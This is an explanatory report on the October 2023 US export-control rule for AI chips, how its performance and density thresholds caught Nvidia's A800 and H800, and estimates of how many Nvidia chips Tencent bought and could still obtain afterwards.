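# The October 2023 US chip export rule and Tencent's loss of access to Nvidia's H800

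## What did the October 2023 rule change, and why did it catch the H800?

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, tightened its controls on AI chips bound for China. The change ended ordinary sales there of the A800 and the H800, two data-centre chips that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with the controls BIS issued in October 2022. One of those customers was Tencent, a Shenzhen company that runs the messaging service WeChat, publishes video games, rents out cloud computing and develops its own family of large AI models, Hunyuan.

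Companies use AI chips for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers, so a chip's arithmetic speed matters for both. Training also depends heavily on the connections between chips. No single chip can train a large model in a useful time, so engineers divide the work among many chips, which have to exchange intermediate results repeatedly. The rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips is its interconnect bandwidth.

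BIS justified the controls on military grounds. In the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and speed up military planning and logistics. The applications that worried it included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic missiles. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, described the aim more broadly. She told reporters that controlling access to computing power would significantly slow China's development of "next generation frontier" AI, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

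The rule covers every buyer in China, whatever their business, so it applied to Tencent even though Tencent is mainly a consumer company and none of these reasons concerns chat or games. BIS justified this breadth by citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which directs civilian technology to military use as well. BIS said the policy made it much harder to identify sales that would serve only civil purposes. One commenter objected that Chinese military systems mostly run on older chips made in China. BIS agreed that this was true of some weapons but said that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design advanced weapons need the best chips. The US chip industry's trade association warned that broad controls without allied support would push foreign customers to other suppliers.

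### The 2022 test and the chips built to pass it

The October 2022 controls applied only to chips that reached both 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second, according to eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules*. The law firm ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) adds that the bandwidth threshold covered chips "programmable to have" that rate, and that the licence requirement applied only to China. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a special reason to approve.

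The control covered only chips that met both thresholds. Nvidia's A100, a standard data-centre chip at the time, met both, with a link that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. To make the A800, Nvidia slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second and left the arithmetic unchanged. Lenovo Press, the technical publishing arm of the server maker Lenovo, gives the link speed as the only difference between the two chips. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it, which addressed the clause about programmable chips.

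The H800, introduced in 2023, was the Chinese-market version of the H100, the A100's much faster successor. AleksandarK reported a similar reduction in link speed in *NVIDIA Prepares H800 Adaptation of H100 GPU for the Chinese Market*. The speed is usually given as 900 gigabytes per second for the H100 and 400 for the H800.

The slower link delays a training run more when the chips spend more of their time exchanging data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chips spend 80% of a run calculating and 20% waiting for data from one another. Cutting the link from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second makes each exchange take 50% longer, so the whole run takes 10% longer. With the H800's deeper cut, the same run would take 25% longer. Engineers can recover part of the lost time by letting chips calculate while data is still on its way. Inference would usually slow down less, because it often needs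 only a few chips working together.

In November 2022, Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, considered the lower rate a significant downgrade for data centres that rely on thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. A year later, BIS concluded that chips below the 2022 thresholds could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It cited open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, but gave no measurements. The two judgements are probably compatible. A loss of 10% or 25% is a serious expense for a company with thousands of chips, but the company can make it up by buying more chips or waiting a little longer, so the loss does little to keep the capability out of China.

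### The new test

The 2023 rule removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, as BIS announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). In one reply to a commenter in the rule's preamble, BIS says it is keeping the parameter, but the text of the new control does not contain it. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around this parameter. A chip's status now depends on its total processing performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

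Total processing performance (TPP) is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. Each multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, as it does on manufacturers' datasheets. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters must use the speed without sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips zeros in the data and which can double the advertised figure. BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Either way the TPP is 4,800, the same performance threshold that the 2022 rule set under a different name.

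Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's advanced logic dies. A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it. Only logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors count, which in practice means dies made on processes of about 16 nanometres or below. The memory stacked next to the processor is excluded. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, because newer designs and processes fit more computing into the same area.

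For data-centre chips the thresholds work as follows:

- An exporter needs a full licence if the chip has a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a performance density of 5.92 or more.
- Below those lines, an exporter to China can use a lighter procedure, a notification to BIS, if the chip has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.
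- Chips below all of these lines need neither.

The notification tier covers what officials called "gray-zone" chips. The exporter tells BIS about the planned sale before the first shipment, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. Chips made for other purposes, such as gaming, are controlled only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, and then only in the notification tier. CSET gives the example of the RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card.

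### The sums for the A800 and H800

The A800 differs from the A100 only in its link, so Nvidia's published speeds for the A100 also give the A800's TPP. For the H800, the calculation below uses the speed of the H100 SXM module, the fastest common version of the H100. The die areas are also those of the A100 and H100.

| Chip | Peak operations per second at 8 bits, without sparsity | TPP | Die area | Performance density |
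|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 624 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.04 |
| H800 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 814 mm² | 19.4 |

Both chips exceed the 4,800 threshold on performance alone. The A800 does so by only 4%, so its result depends on Lenovo's statement that only the link had changed. The H800's TPP is more than three times the threshold, and Nvidia would have had to remove about 70% of the chip's computing speed to bring it below 4,800. Even the slower plug-in card version of the H100 has a TPP of about 12,100.

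BIS could therefore have caught both chips just by deleting the interconnect criterion. The 2022 rule had exempted the H800 only because its interconnect was slow, so without that criterion the old performance threshold would have covered it.

The rule that BIS wrote would control both the A800 and the H800 even without its new density threshold, although Export Compliance Daily reported at the time that the administration credited that threshold with capturing them. Both chips do exceed the threshold of 5.92, with densities of 6.04 and 19.4 respectively, and BIS could have caught them by keeping the old two-part test and adding the density threshold as a separate test. In the rule as written, the threshold mainly affects smaller chips.

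Imagine the A100's circuits spread over three separate chips, each a third of the size. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and three of them would do the arithmetic of one A100. With only a performance threshold in place, a Chinese buyer could order three times as many chips and lose little. Density closes this route, because making a chip smaller does not lower its computing power per square millimetre. Each of the three would still have a density of 6.04 and would still need a full licence. One official told reporters that the parameter was meant to prevent "chiplet workarounds", in which buyers string smaller chips together to reach similar performance. (BIS already added up the performance of chips mounted on the same circuit board. The new threshold matters for chips that a buyer purchases separately and connects later.)

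According to CSET, simply lowering the performance threshold to 1,600 would have covered old data-centre chips that the government did not want to control. Nvidia's V100, from 2017, has a TPP of about 2,000 on a die of 815 square millimetres. Its density is about 2.5, so exporting it requires neither a licence nor a notification.

By the same arithmetic, the rule left little room for a new chip aimed at China. At a TPP of 2,400, a chip would need more than 1,500 square millimetres of advanced logic, nearly twice the area of the A100's die, to get its density below 1.6 and avoid the notification tier. Just under 2,400, the density limit rises to 3.2, which a large die with modest speed can meet. Nvidia later placed the H20, its much slower replacement for the Chinese market, in that range.

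Nvidia (2023) told the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 17 October that the A800 and H800 would now need a licence for export to China, as would the A100, the H100 and several other chips. It expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because demand elsewhere was strong. BIS set 17 November 2023 as the rule's effective date, but the government then brought it forward for Nvidia's data-centre chips.

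### Licences, subsidiaries and rented chips

Exporters could formally still apply for a licence, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for China, and CSET expected the government to refuse most applications to send an H100 there. BIS forecast only about 200 additional licence applications a year from the new rule, compared with 3,000 notifications.

The rule also covers Chinese companies abroad. BIS cited credible reports that they were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centres outside China, so it added a licence requirement based on where a buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. CSET noted that BIS had never before used headquarters this way to address circumvention. Incorporation outside China therefore does not exempt Tencent, whose parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Shenzhen.

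The strictness of the licence requirement depends on the country of delivery. The 2023 rule extended the chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, many of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. In Saudi Arabia, one of the 43, a French cloud company's subsidiary could expect approval for an H100, while BIS would probably refuse the same chip to a subsidiary of Alibaba, another Chinese technology company. Outside this group of countries, most buyers need no licence, but Chinese companies do. In CSET's example, an exporter must apply for a licence to sell an H100 to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany, and BIS would probably review the application case by case, without a presumption of denial. On paper, Tencent therefore had a better chance of buying advanced chips for use in Germany than in China.

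The rule restricted the export of chips but not their rental. A company can train a model on chips it does not own by paying a cloud provider for access over the internet, and one commenter had warned BIS that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries this way. BIS replied that it shared the concern and was still considering a regulatory response. In the meantime, it asked cloud companies how they might recognise a customer developing a powerful model and what further rules would be workable for them. Elizabeth Rosenberg of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, remarked on the omission that same week. CSET read the rule as still allowing Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries to rent advanced chips from cloud providers headquartered outside the arms-embargoed countries, including American ones. Tencent could no longer buy an H100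 without a licence, but the October 2023 rule did not stop it from renting one from an American company.

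## Did Chinese buyers get their chips before the rule took effect?

Chinese companies had begun buying heavily months before BIS announced the rule. On 9 August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Tencent, Alibaba, the search company Baidu and TikTok's owner ByteDance had ordered Nvidia chips worth $5 billion, according to Malay Mail (2023). About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and $4 billion was for chips due in 2024.

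The $5 billion is the total for all four companies, not the amount each one ordered. Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips* gives the same combined figures. The Financial Times put ByteDance's own order for 2024 at almost 70,000 A800s for about $700 million, which rules out $5 billion each. If that figure and the four companies' $4 billion total for 2024 are both right, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu together had ordered about $3.3 billion of chips for 2024, but the newspaper did not break that sum down. ByteDance's order works out at about $10,000 a chip. At that price, $4 billion would buy about 400,000 A800s, or fewer chips if the orders included the more expensive H800.

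All of these figures came from unnamed people, including two close to Nvidia who gave the $4 billion figure. Nvidia and the four buyers declined to comment to the Financial Times. Nvidia then told a Chinese business news service that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead (Yicai Global, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). Nvidia's statement is consistent with the reported orders but does not confirm them.

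It is hard to tell how much of this buying was stockpiling, because the companies had two reasons to order early. They feared that the US would ban the A800 too, and they faced a worldwide shortage of Nvidia chips just as they were starting to build large language models. Employees told the Financial Times that at the start of 2023 most Chinese internet companies had at most a few thousand chips suitable for training such models. By August ByteDance had at least 10,000 Nvidia chips, Alibaba's cloud business had received thousands of H800s, and Tencent's cloud business had been offering H800 servers for rent since April. One distributor said the price of an A800 had risen by more than 50%.

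### Six days instead of a month

BIS announced the rule on 17 October and set it to take effect on 17 November. One commenter on the 2022 controls had asked for more time so that companies could study new rules and set up compliance procedures, and another said that BIS itself had not seemed ready to advise the public on the 2022 rule. In reply, BIS agreed that a longer delay reduces confusion and improves compliance, but it was reluctant to allow one because buyers can use the time to stockpile. It argued that if the 2022 rule had come with a six-month delay, Chinese buyers could have acquired key chipmaking equipment and stockpiled parts for future supercomputers. For the 2023 rule it settled on 30 days, with earlier dates where it considered them warranted.

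The thirty-day window still gave Nvidia time to plan some early deliveries. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of October that Nvidia had been trying to ship some 2024 orders before the rule took effect (Lim, 2023, *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*). The government ended the window after six days, on 23 October, when it told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia disclosed the notice the next day and listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*. The notice reached Nvidia two days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

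The rule also controls the L4 and L40, two slower data-centre chips, and the RTX 4090 gaming card. Nvidia did not list these among the products covered by the notice, so the November date apparently still applied to them.

Nvidia gave no reason for the change in its filing, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, and a BIS spokesperson declined to comment to Export Compliance Daily. The most likely explanation is BIS's own argument about stockpiling, and the choice of chips fits it. Nvidia had named the A800 and H800 as controlled on the day of the announcement, so it did not need a month to work out whether the rule covered them. For those two chips, the remaining 25 days would have been useful mainly for making deliveries. BIS had also acted before releasing its 2022 rule, by sending letters that restricted AI chip exports to China by Nvidia and certain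 other companies.

### The orders for 2024

The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had finished delivering its Chinese orders for 2023, but that delivery of more than $5 billion of orders for 2024 was uncertain. The newspaper named Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu among the buyers, but not Tencent. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and attributed the $5 billion figure to only one of them. The South China Morning Post's *US chip maker Nvidia's shares drop after report of cancelled China orders* (2023) gave the sum as "up to" $5 billion.

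The Journal's $5 billion covers 2024 alone and an unspecified group of major Chinese companies, while the $5 billion in the August report covers four companies and two years of deliveries. If both figures are accurate, either the four companies ordered more between August and October or the Journal's source counted more buyers. The Journal named companies only as examples, so its list doesn't show that Tencent had nothing on order. The Financial Times had counted Tencent among the buyers of chips for 2024.

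The early date hurt Chinese buyers because Nvidia had planned to deliver most of their chips later. The Journal's sources said that Nvidia had not prioritized producing the A800 and H800 in 2023 and intended to sell more of them in 2024. The August figures, $1 billion for the first year and $4 billion for the second, are consistent with that plan.

In the weeks before 17 October, as the industry speculated that the A800 and H800 would be banned next, some Chinese companies tried to prepare by talking to Nvidia about buying more L40S chips. The L40S is better suited to inference than to training, so it could only have partly replaced the other two, and the rule ended up covering it as well.

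After the announcement, Nvidia stopped taking new Chinese orders for its advanced chips, the Journal's sources said, and it could deliver existing orders only with a licence. On 21 November, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was working with some customers in China and the Middle East to obtain licences, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*. In its annual report for the year to January 2024, Nvidia (2024) said it had received no licences to ship the restricted products to China. The notification procedure for less powerful chips had also produced no approvals for Chinese customers.

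Nvidia did not confirm the $5 billion figure, so the exact value of the lost orders is uncertain. A spokesperson told Fortune that demand was high and that the company was working to allocate its advanced chips to customers in the US and elsewhere.

### Nvidia's sales to China after the rule

When Nvidia disclosed the early date, it repeated its forecast that the rule would have no meaningful near-term effect on its results. On the November call, Kress said that sales to China and other affected destinations of products that now needed a licence had made up about 20 to 25% of data-centre revenue over the past few quarters. She expected these sales to fall sharply in the quarter to 28 January 2024, but expected growth elsewhere to more than offset the decline. Nvidia forecast total revenue of about $20 billion for that quarter, and Kress acknowledged that the forecast would have been higher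 without the new rule (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*).

Both predictions proved right. Data-centre revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter to $18.4 billion, even though data-centre sales to China "declined significantly", according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*. China's share of data-centre revenue fell to a mid-single-digit percentage.

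Nvidia reported its Chinese sales as percentages, not in dollars, so the dollar figures here are estimates. If "mid-single-digit" means 4 to 6%, China bought $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion of data-centre products that quarter. Nvidia put China's share for the fiscal year at 14%, which implies an average of 19 or 20% over the first three quarters. At that share, sales to China in the quarter to 29 October would have been nearly $3 billion, so the rule cut them by roughly two thirds.

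Nvidia's main objection concerned the longer term. Earlier in 2023 Kress had warned that the US chip industry would permanently lose opportunities if sales of AI chips to China were prohibited, the Journal reported. According to Nvidia's annual report, controls encourage Chinese customers to look for other suppliers, and even the possibility of further controls lowers demand for Nvidia's products, because some competitors are less likely to face them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, suggested in May 2023 that losing the Chinese market would leave the US with less need for new chip factories.

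Nvidia had an obvious interest in making this case, and one quarter of results cannot show whether a loss is permanent. In the short term the company lost little, because other customers wanted the chips. But there was some early support for the longer-term argument. According to *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'* (Lim, 2024), Chinese customers were turning to domestic chips by February 2024. Nvidia's downgraded chips for China were closer in performance to cheaper Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers were marketing theirs as safer in case the US tightened its controls again.

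### How much arrived in time

No filing or press report shows a large delivery to China between 17 and 23 October, and at its normal rate of sales Nvidia would have delivered little in those six days. Its data-centre revenue was $14.5 billion in the quarter to 29 October, and 20 to 25% of that came from the affected products and destinations. That share is $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion, or about $200 million every six days. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $5 billion of chips for 2024, so six days of sales would have covered around 4% of those orders.

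Even with the full month, from 17 October to 17 November, Nvidia would have delivered only $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion of chips at its normal rate, at most about a quarter of those orders. It might have delivered faster by drawing on stock or putting Chinese customers first, but its spokesperson said advanced chips often take a long time to build. On this estimate, Chinese buyers lost about $1 billion of chips because of the early notice, and they would have lost most of the rest anyway when the rule took effect in November.

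Nvidia's total revenue from China offers a rough check on whether customers there rushed to buy before the ban. Customers with billing addresses in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $4.03 billion in the quarter to 29 October, according to a table from Nvidia's quarterly report reproduced by CapEdge. That was 3.5 times as much as a year earlier, but Nvidia's worldwide revenue tripled over the same period. China's share was 22%, compared with 21% in the first half of the fiscal year, a difference worth only a little over $200 million. A billion-dollar burst of deliveries in October would probably have raised the share further. The check is rough because the figures cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards, and a billing address does not always show where the chips went.

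The nearly constant share also makes it harder to attribute the buying to fear of a ban, since Nvidia's other customers were increasing their purchases almost as quickly. Most of the chips that Chinese companies obtained must have arrived before the announcement on 17 October. Nvidia's percentages imply data-centre sales to China of roughly $5.5 billion to $6 billion in the nine months to 29 October, and only the last twelve days came after the announcement. This total is several times the $1 billion of A800s in the Financial Times report because it also covers H800s, networking equipment and all of Nvidia's other Chinese customers.

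## How many Nvidia chips did Tencent have?

On a results call on 15 November, about three weeks after the US government stopped deliveries, an analyst asked how the chip ban would affect Tencent's AI plans. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, answered that the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China and had been the first to order the H800. He said it had enough chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations, so the ban would not really affect the model in the near future (Tencent, 2023).

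Lau did not say how many chips Tencent had or, as Toh noted in *Tencent says it stockpiled Nvidia chips but seeks Chinese replacements*, when it had bought them. Tencent's cloud business had been offering H800 servers since April 2023, so the company probably placed its first order before then. Bloomberg Law's *Tencent Stockpiled Nvidia AI Chips for 'a Couple of Generations'* (2023) and other reports called the chips a stockpile. Lau spoke only of ordering early and having a good inventory, which Tencent could also have done because of the chip shortage.

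"Enough for a couple more generations" is best read as meaning that Tencent expected its existing chips to be sufficient for the next, larger models, since training does not use chips up. Lau said the next Hunyuan would use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model processes each piece of text. This takes less computing than running a conventional model of the same size.

Lau did expect the ban to hurt Tencent's ability to rent out AI chips through its cloud. He said the company would have to use its chips more efficiently, look for a Chinese source of training chips, and try to move much of its inference to weaker chips so that it could keep most of the fast ones for training. John Lo, the chief financial officer, expected spending on equipment such as servers to take about the same share of revenue in 2024 as in 2023, but said Tencent would spend another 1% of revenue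 if it could get more AI chips. Based on Tencent's revenue at the time, that was about 6 billion yuan a year, or more than $800 million.

Lau had an interest in reassuring investors, and outsiders could not easily check his comparison because neither Tencent nor its rivals published their chip counts. The available numbers come from analysts.

### Omdia's estimate for 2023

The market research firm Omdia estimated that Tencent bought 50,000 H800s in 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *Who grabbed the most NVIDIA GPUs this year?* (2023). Omdia gave the same figure for Google, Amazon and Oracle, and 150,000 H100s each for Microsoft and Meta. It put Baidu at 30,000 and Alibaba at 25,000, which fits Lau's claim about Tencent's position in China. Wallstreetcn gave no figure for ByteDance.

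Reports disagree about the period these numbers cover. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold half a million H100 AI GPUs in Q3* presented them alongside Nvidia's sales for the third quarter of 2023, as if Tencent had bought 50,000 chips in three months. But the figures for the nine buyers in Wallstreetcn's article add up to 595,000 chips. Omdia's own *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*, by Galabov, Sukumaran and Lewis, put Nvidia's shipments of H100s and A100s to all customers that quarter lower, at nearly half a million.

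The figures therefore almost certainly cover the whole year. SiliconANGLE's *Demand for AI sparks increase in data center server spending* (2023) and Maruccia's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing* both described the numbers for Microsoft and Meta as what they were expected to receive by the end of 2023. A year later the Financial Times reported, using Omdia's data, that Microsoft's 485,000 chips for 2024 were more than triple its purchases of the same generation in 2023. That puts its 2023 total below about 162,000, so 150,000 is plausible for the full year but not for a single quarter.

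SiliconANGLE's article appeared on 27 November, five weeks after the cut-off on 23 October. Omdia's text mentions the results Nvidia published on 21 November, but Omdia may have collected its customer data earlier. The figures for the American companies were partly a forecast, since the year had more than a month left. Tencent's figure of 50,000 is right only if the chips had arrived by the cut-off. They probably had, if the Wall Street Journal was correct that Nvidia had finished delivering its Chinese orders for 2023. But Omdia may instead have forecast the figure before the cut-off and never revised it.

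Omdia's chart counts only H100s and H800s. The Information showed it to chip experts and AI practitioners, who said it looked "directionally accurate". Their assessment supports the rough ranking more than the exact figure of 50,000.

### Could Tencent have afforded 50,000 H800s?

Omdia bases its estimates on companies' published capital spending, server shipments and supply chain information, according to *Microsoft acquires twice as many Nvidia AI chips as tech rivals*, Today in the Markets' repost of the Financial Times report. Tencent's accounts do not list its spending on Nvidia chips, but they put an upper limit on how many it could have bought.

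Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the price of an H800 at $25,000 to $35,000. It cites a Reuters report that a server with eight of them sold for 2 million yuan, or about $280,000. At Epoch AI's prices, 50,000 H800s would have cost $1.25 billion to $1.75 billion, or roughly 9 billion to 12.6 billion yuan. At the reported server price, they would have cost 12.5 billion yuan.

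Lo put Tencent's operating capital spending, which includes chips and servers, at 3 to 3.5% of revenue for 2023. Revenue was 155 billion yuan in the third quarter. If the other quarters were similar, operating capital spending for the year was about 19 billion to 22 billion yuan. 50,000 H800s would have cost between 40% and two thirds of that, a large but believable share for one product. In the third quarter, operating capital spending rose to 6.6 billion yuan, more than five times the figure a year earlier, and Tencent attributed the increase to AI chips and servers.

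Judging by the same figures, Tencent probably did not buy all 50,000 chips in one quarter. Even at the lowest price, they would have cost 9 billion yuan, well above Tencent's total spending on equipment that quarter.

Tencent must also have paid much less than the highest prices on the Chinese market. Li (2023) reported that distributors were charging 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for an A800 or H800 in July, and sometimes 500,000. At 500,000 yuan each, 50,000 chips would have cost 25 billion yuan, more than Tencent's equipment budget for the year. According to Li, big internet companies relied on their existing relationships with Nvidia to get chips.

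This check is only partly independent, because Omdia also starts from capital spending. A separate check uses Nvidia's revenue. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using its comments to investors, and then dividing each part by an average price. Nvidia has not published separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI infers how many were sold from how much Chinese customers bought while they were on sale.

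The same method can test Omdia's figures. Nvidia's data-centre sales to China were roughly $5.5 billion to $6 billion in the nine months to 29 October 2023. Networking equipment usually makes up 15 to 20% of data-centre revenue, which leaves about $4.5 billion to $5 billion for chips. At $30,000 each, the 105,000 H800s that Omdia attributed to Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba would have cost $3.2 billion. The 100,000 A800s in the Financial Times report on Chinese orders add $1 billion. That leaves only $300 million to $800 million for any H800s ByteDance bought and for all of Nvidia's other Chinese customers. Omdia's figures fit within Nvidia's sales, but Tencent is unlikely to have bought far more than 50,000 H800s unless it paid less or its rivals bought fewer.

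TrendForce (2023), another market research firm, projected that ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent would together receive about 6.3% of the year's shipments of high-end AI servers. If Nvidia shipped 1.5 million chips in 2023, a round number in line with Omdia's quarterly figures, 6.3% would be about 95,000 chips. That is slightly below Omdia's total for only three of the four companies. The two firms count slightly different things, but their estimates are of the same order of magnitude.

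### 230,000 chips in 2024, and what they were worth

Omdia's estimate for 2024 was far higher, at about 230,000 Nvidia chips ordered by Tencent and the same number by ByteDance. These included H20s, the slower model that Nvidia could still sell in China. In *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*, Confino (2024) ranked the two companies as Nvidia's largest customers after Microsoft, just ahead of Meta with 224,000. Nvidia declined to comment on the estimates.

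The figure of 230,000 chips is plausible. Analysts quoted by Reuters thought Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024, so Tencent would have taken a little under a quarter of them. Estimating their computing power requires knowing which chips Tencent received. heise online's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators* described the Chinese purchases as a mix of H800s and H20s, but as of early 2024 Nvidia had no licence to ship H800s to China, so the simplest assumption is that all 230,000 were H20s.

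The table converts them into H800s, using the specifications usually given for the two chips. The speeds are without sparsity.

| Measure | H800 | H20 | H800s needed to match 230,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 989 trillion | 148 trillion | about 34,000 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | about 276,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB per second | 4.0 TB per second | about 275,000 |

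In arithmetic speed an H20 is worth about 15% of an H800. The export rule provides a check on this ratio: 148 trillion operations at 16 bits give the H20 a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 line and 15% of the H800's 15,832. (heise online wrote that the H20 has half the computing power of its predecessor, but a chip half as fast as the H800 would have a TPP of about 7,900 and would need a full licence.)

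By this measure, Tencent's 230,000 chips in 2024 added less computing power than its 50,000 in 2023. This result depends heavily on the assumption that all the 2024 chips were H20s. If 18,000 of them (8%) had been H800s, the two years would have been about equal.

Arithmetic speed is the right measure for most training, which keeps the chip's processors busy, but it understates the H20's value for inference. To generate each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. When a chip serves only a few users, it spends much of its time waiting for that data, so the H20, which has faster memory, can be slightly quicker than the H800. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read each parameter once and use it for all of them, so arithmetic speed becomes the limit again and the H800 is faster.

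The H20's larger memory also lets a model fit on fewer chips, and the H20 can exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 400 for the H800. Depending on the task, 230,000 H20s could therefore do the work of between 34,000 and somewhat more than 230,000 H800s. The H20s suited Lau's plan to move inference to weaker chips and keep the fast ones for training.

### Chips shipped and chips in service

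Omdia's two estimates add up to 280,000 chips, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 84,000 H800s. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Chinese customers have officially bought Nvidia chips equal to 400,000 H100s since 2022. The H800 and H100 have the same arithmetic speed, so Tencent's chips would be roughly a fifth of that total. This is a believable share for one of the country's largest buyers, although Epoch AI's total also includes chips sold after 2024. Epoch AI gives no separate figure for Tencent.

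The figures of 280,000 and 84,000 don't measure Tencent's installed base, meaning all the AI chips it has in service at a given time. Omdia's figure for 2023 leaves out A100s and A800s. Chinese customers bought an estimated 10 to 20% of Nvidia's A100s before the 2022 controls, and Tencent was one of four companies that together ordered 100,000 A800s for 2023. How they split the order is unknown, but an equal share would have given Tencent 25,000 A800s, with the combined arithmetic speed of about 8,000 H800s.

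Epoch AI assumes that a data-centre chip lasts three to six years, so some of Tencent's A100s, a model that Nvidia first shipped in 2020, could already have been out of use by the end of 2024. New chips also take time to enter service, because Nvidia often delivers them to a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before those servers are running in a data centre. Some of the chips in Omdia's 2024 figure may not have been in use until 2025.

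Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought Nvidia chips equivalent to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, possibly more than Chinese customers had bought officially since 2022. Epoch AI lists the buyers of smuggled chips separately from official customers and does not know how much the two groups overlap, so its estimate can't be used to add chips to Tencent's total.

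Finally, the number of chips Tencent bought differs from the number it could use. These estimates of its purchases include chips that its cloud business rents to customers, which are not available for training Hunyuan. They leave out chips that Tencent rents from another company, because those count as their owner's purchases.

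## What could Tencent still obtain, and did the loss slow it down?

After October 2023, Tencent could still add computing power by buying weaker Nvidia chips, buying Chinese chips, or renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The weaker chips suit inference better than training, so Tencent had reason to use all three.

### The H20

The H20, which went on sale in 2024, has the same 814 mm² die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic circuitry disabled. Dividing the H20's TPP of 2,368 by the die area gives a performance density of 2.91. The table compares these values with the thresholds the Bureau of Industry and Security set in 2023.

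| Procedure | Threshold | Why the H20 escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP is 2,368 |
| Full licence | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Density is 2.91 |
| Notification | TPP of 2,400 or more and density of 1.6 or more | TPP is 2,368 |
| Notification | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 3.2 or more | Density is 2.91 |

The H20's TPP is only 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. The chip also needs its large die, because at this TPP it must have more than 740 mm² of advanced logic to keep its density below 3.2. Its disabled circuits count towards that area.

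The H20 has only 15% of the H800's arithmetic speed, so a company would need nearly seven H20s to replace one H800 in training. At the chips' rated power, seven H20s would draw about 2,800 watts, compared with 700 for one H800.

Demand for Nvidia's H20 jumped in early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January, and Tencent and other companies built it into their products, which required a lot of inference. Reuters reported in February that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had sharply increased their H20 orders. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending 27 April and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion.

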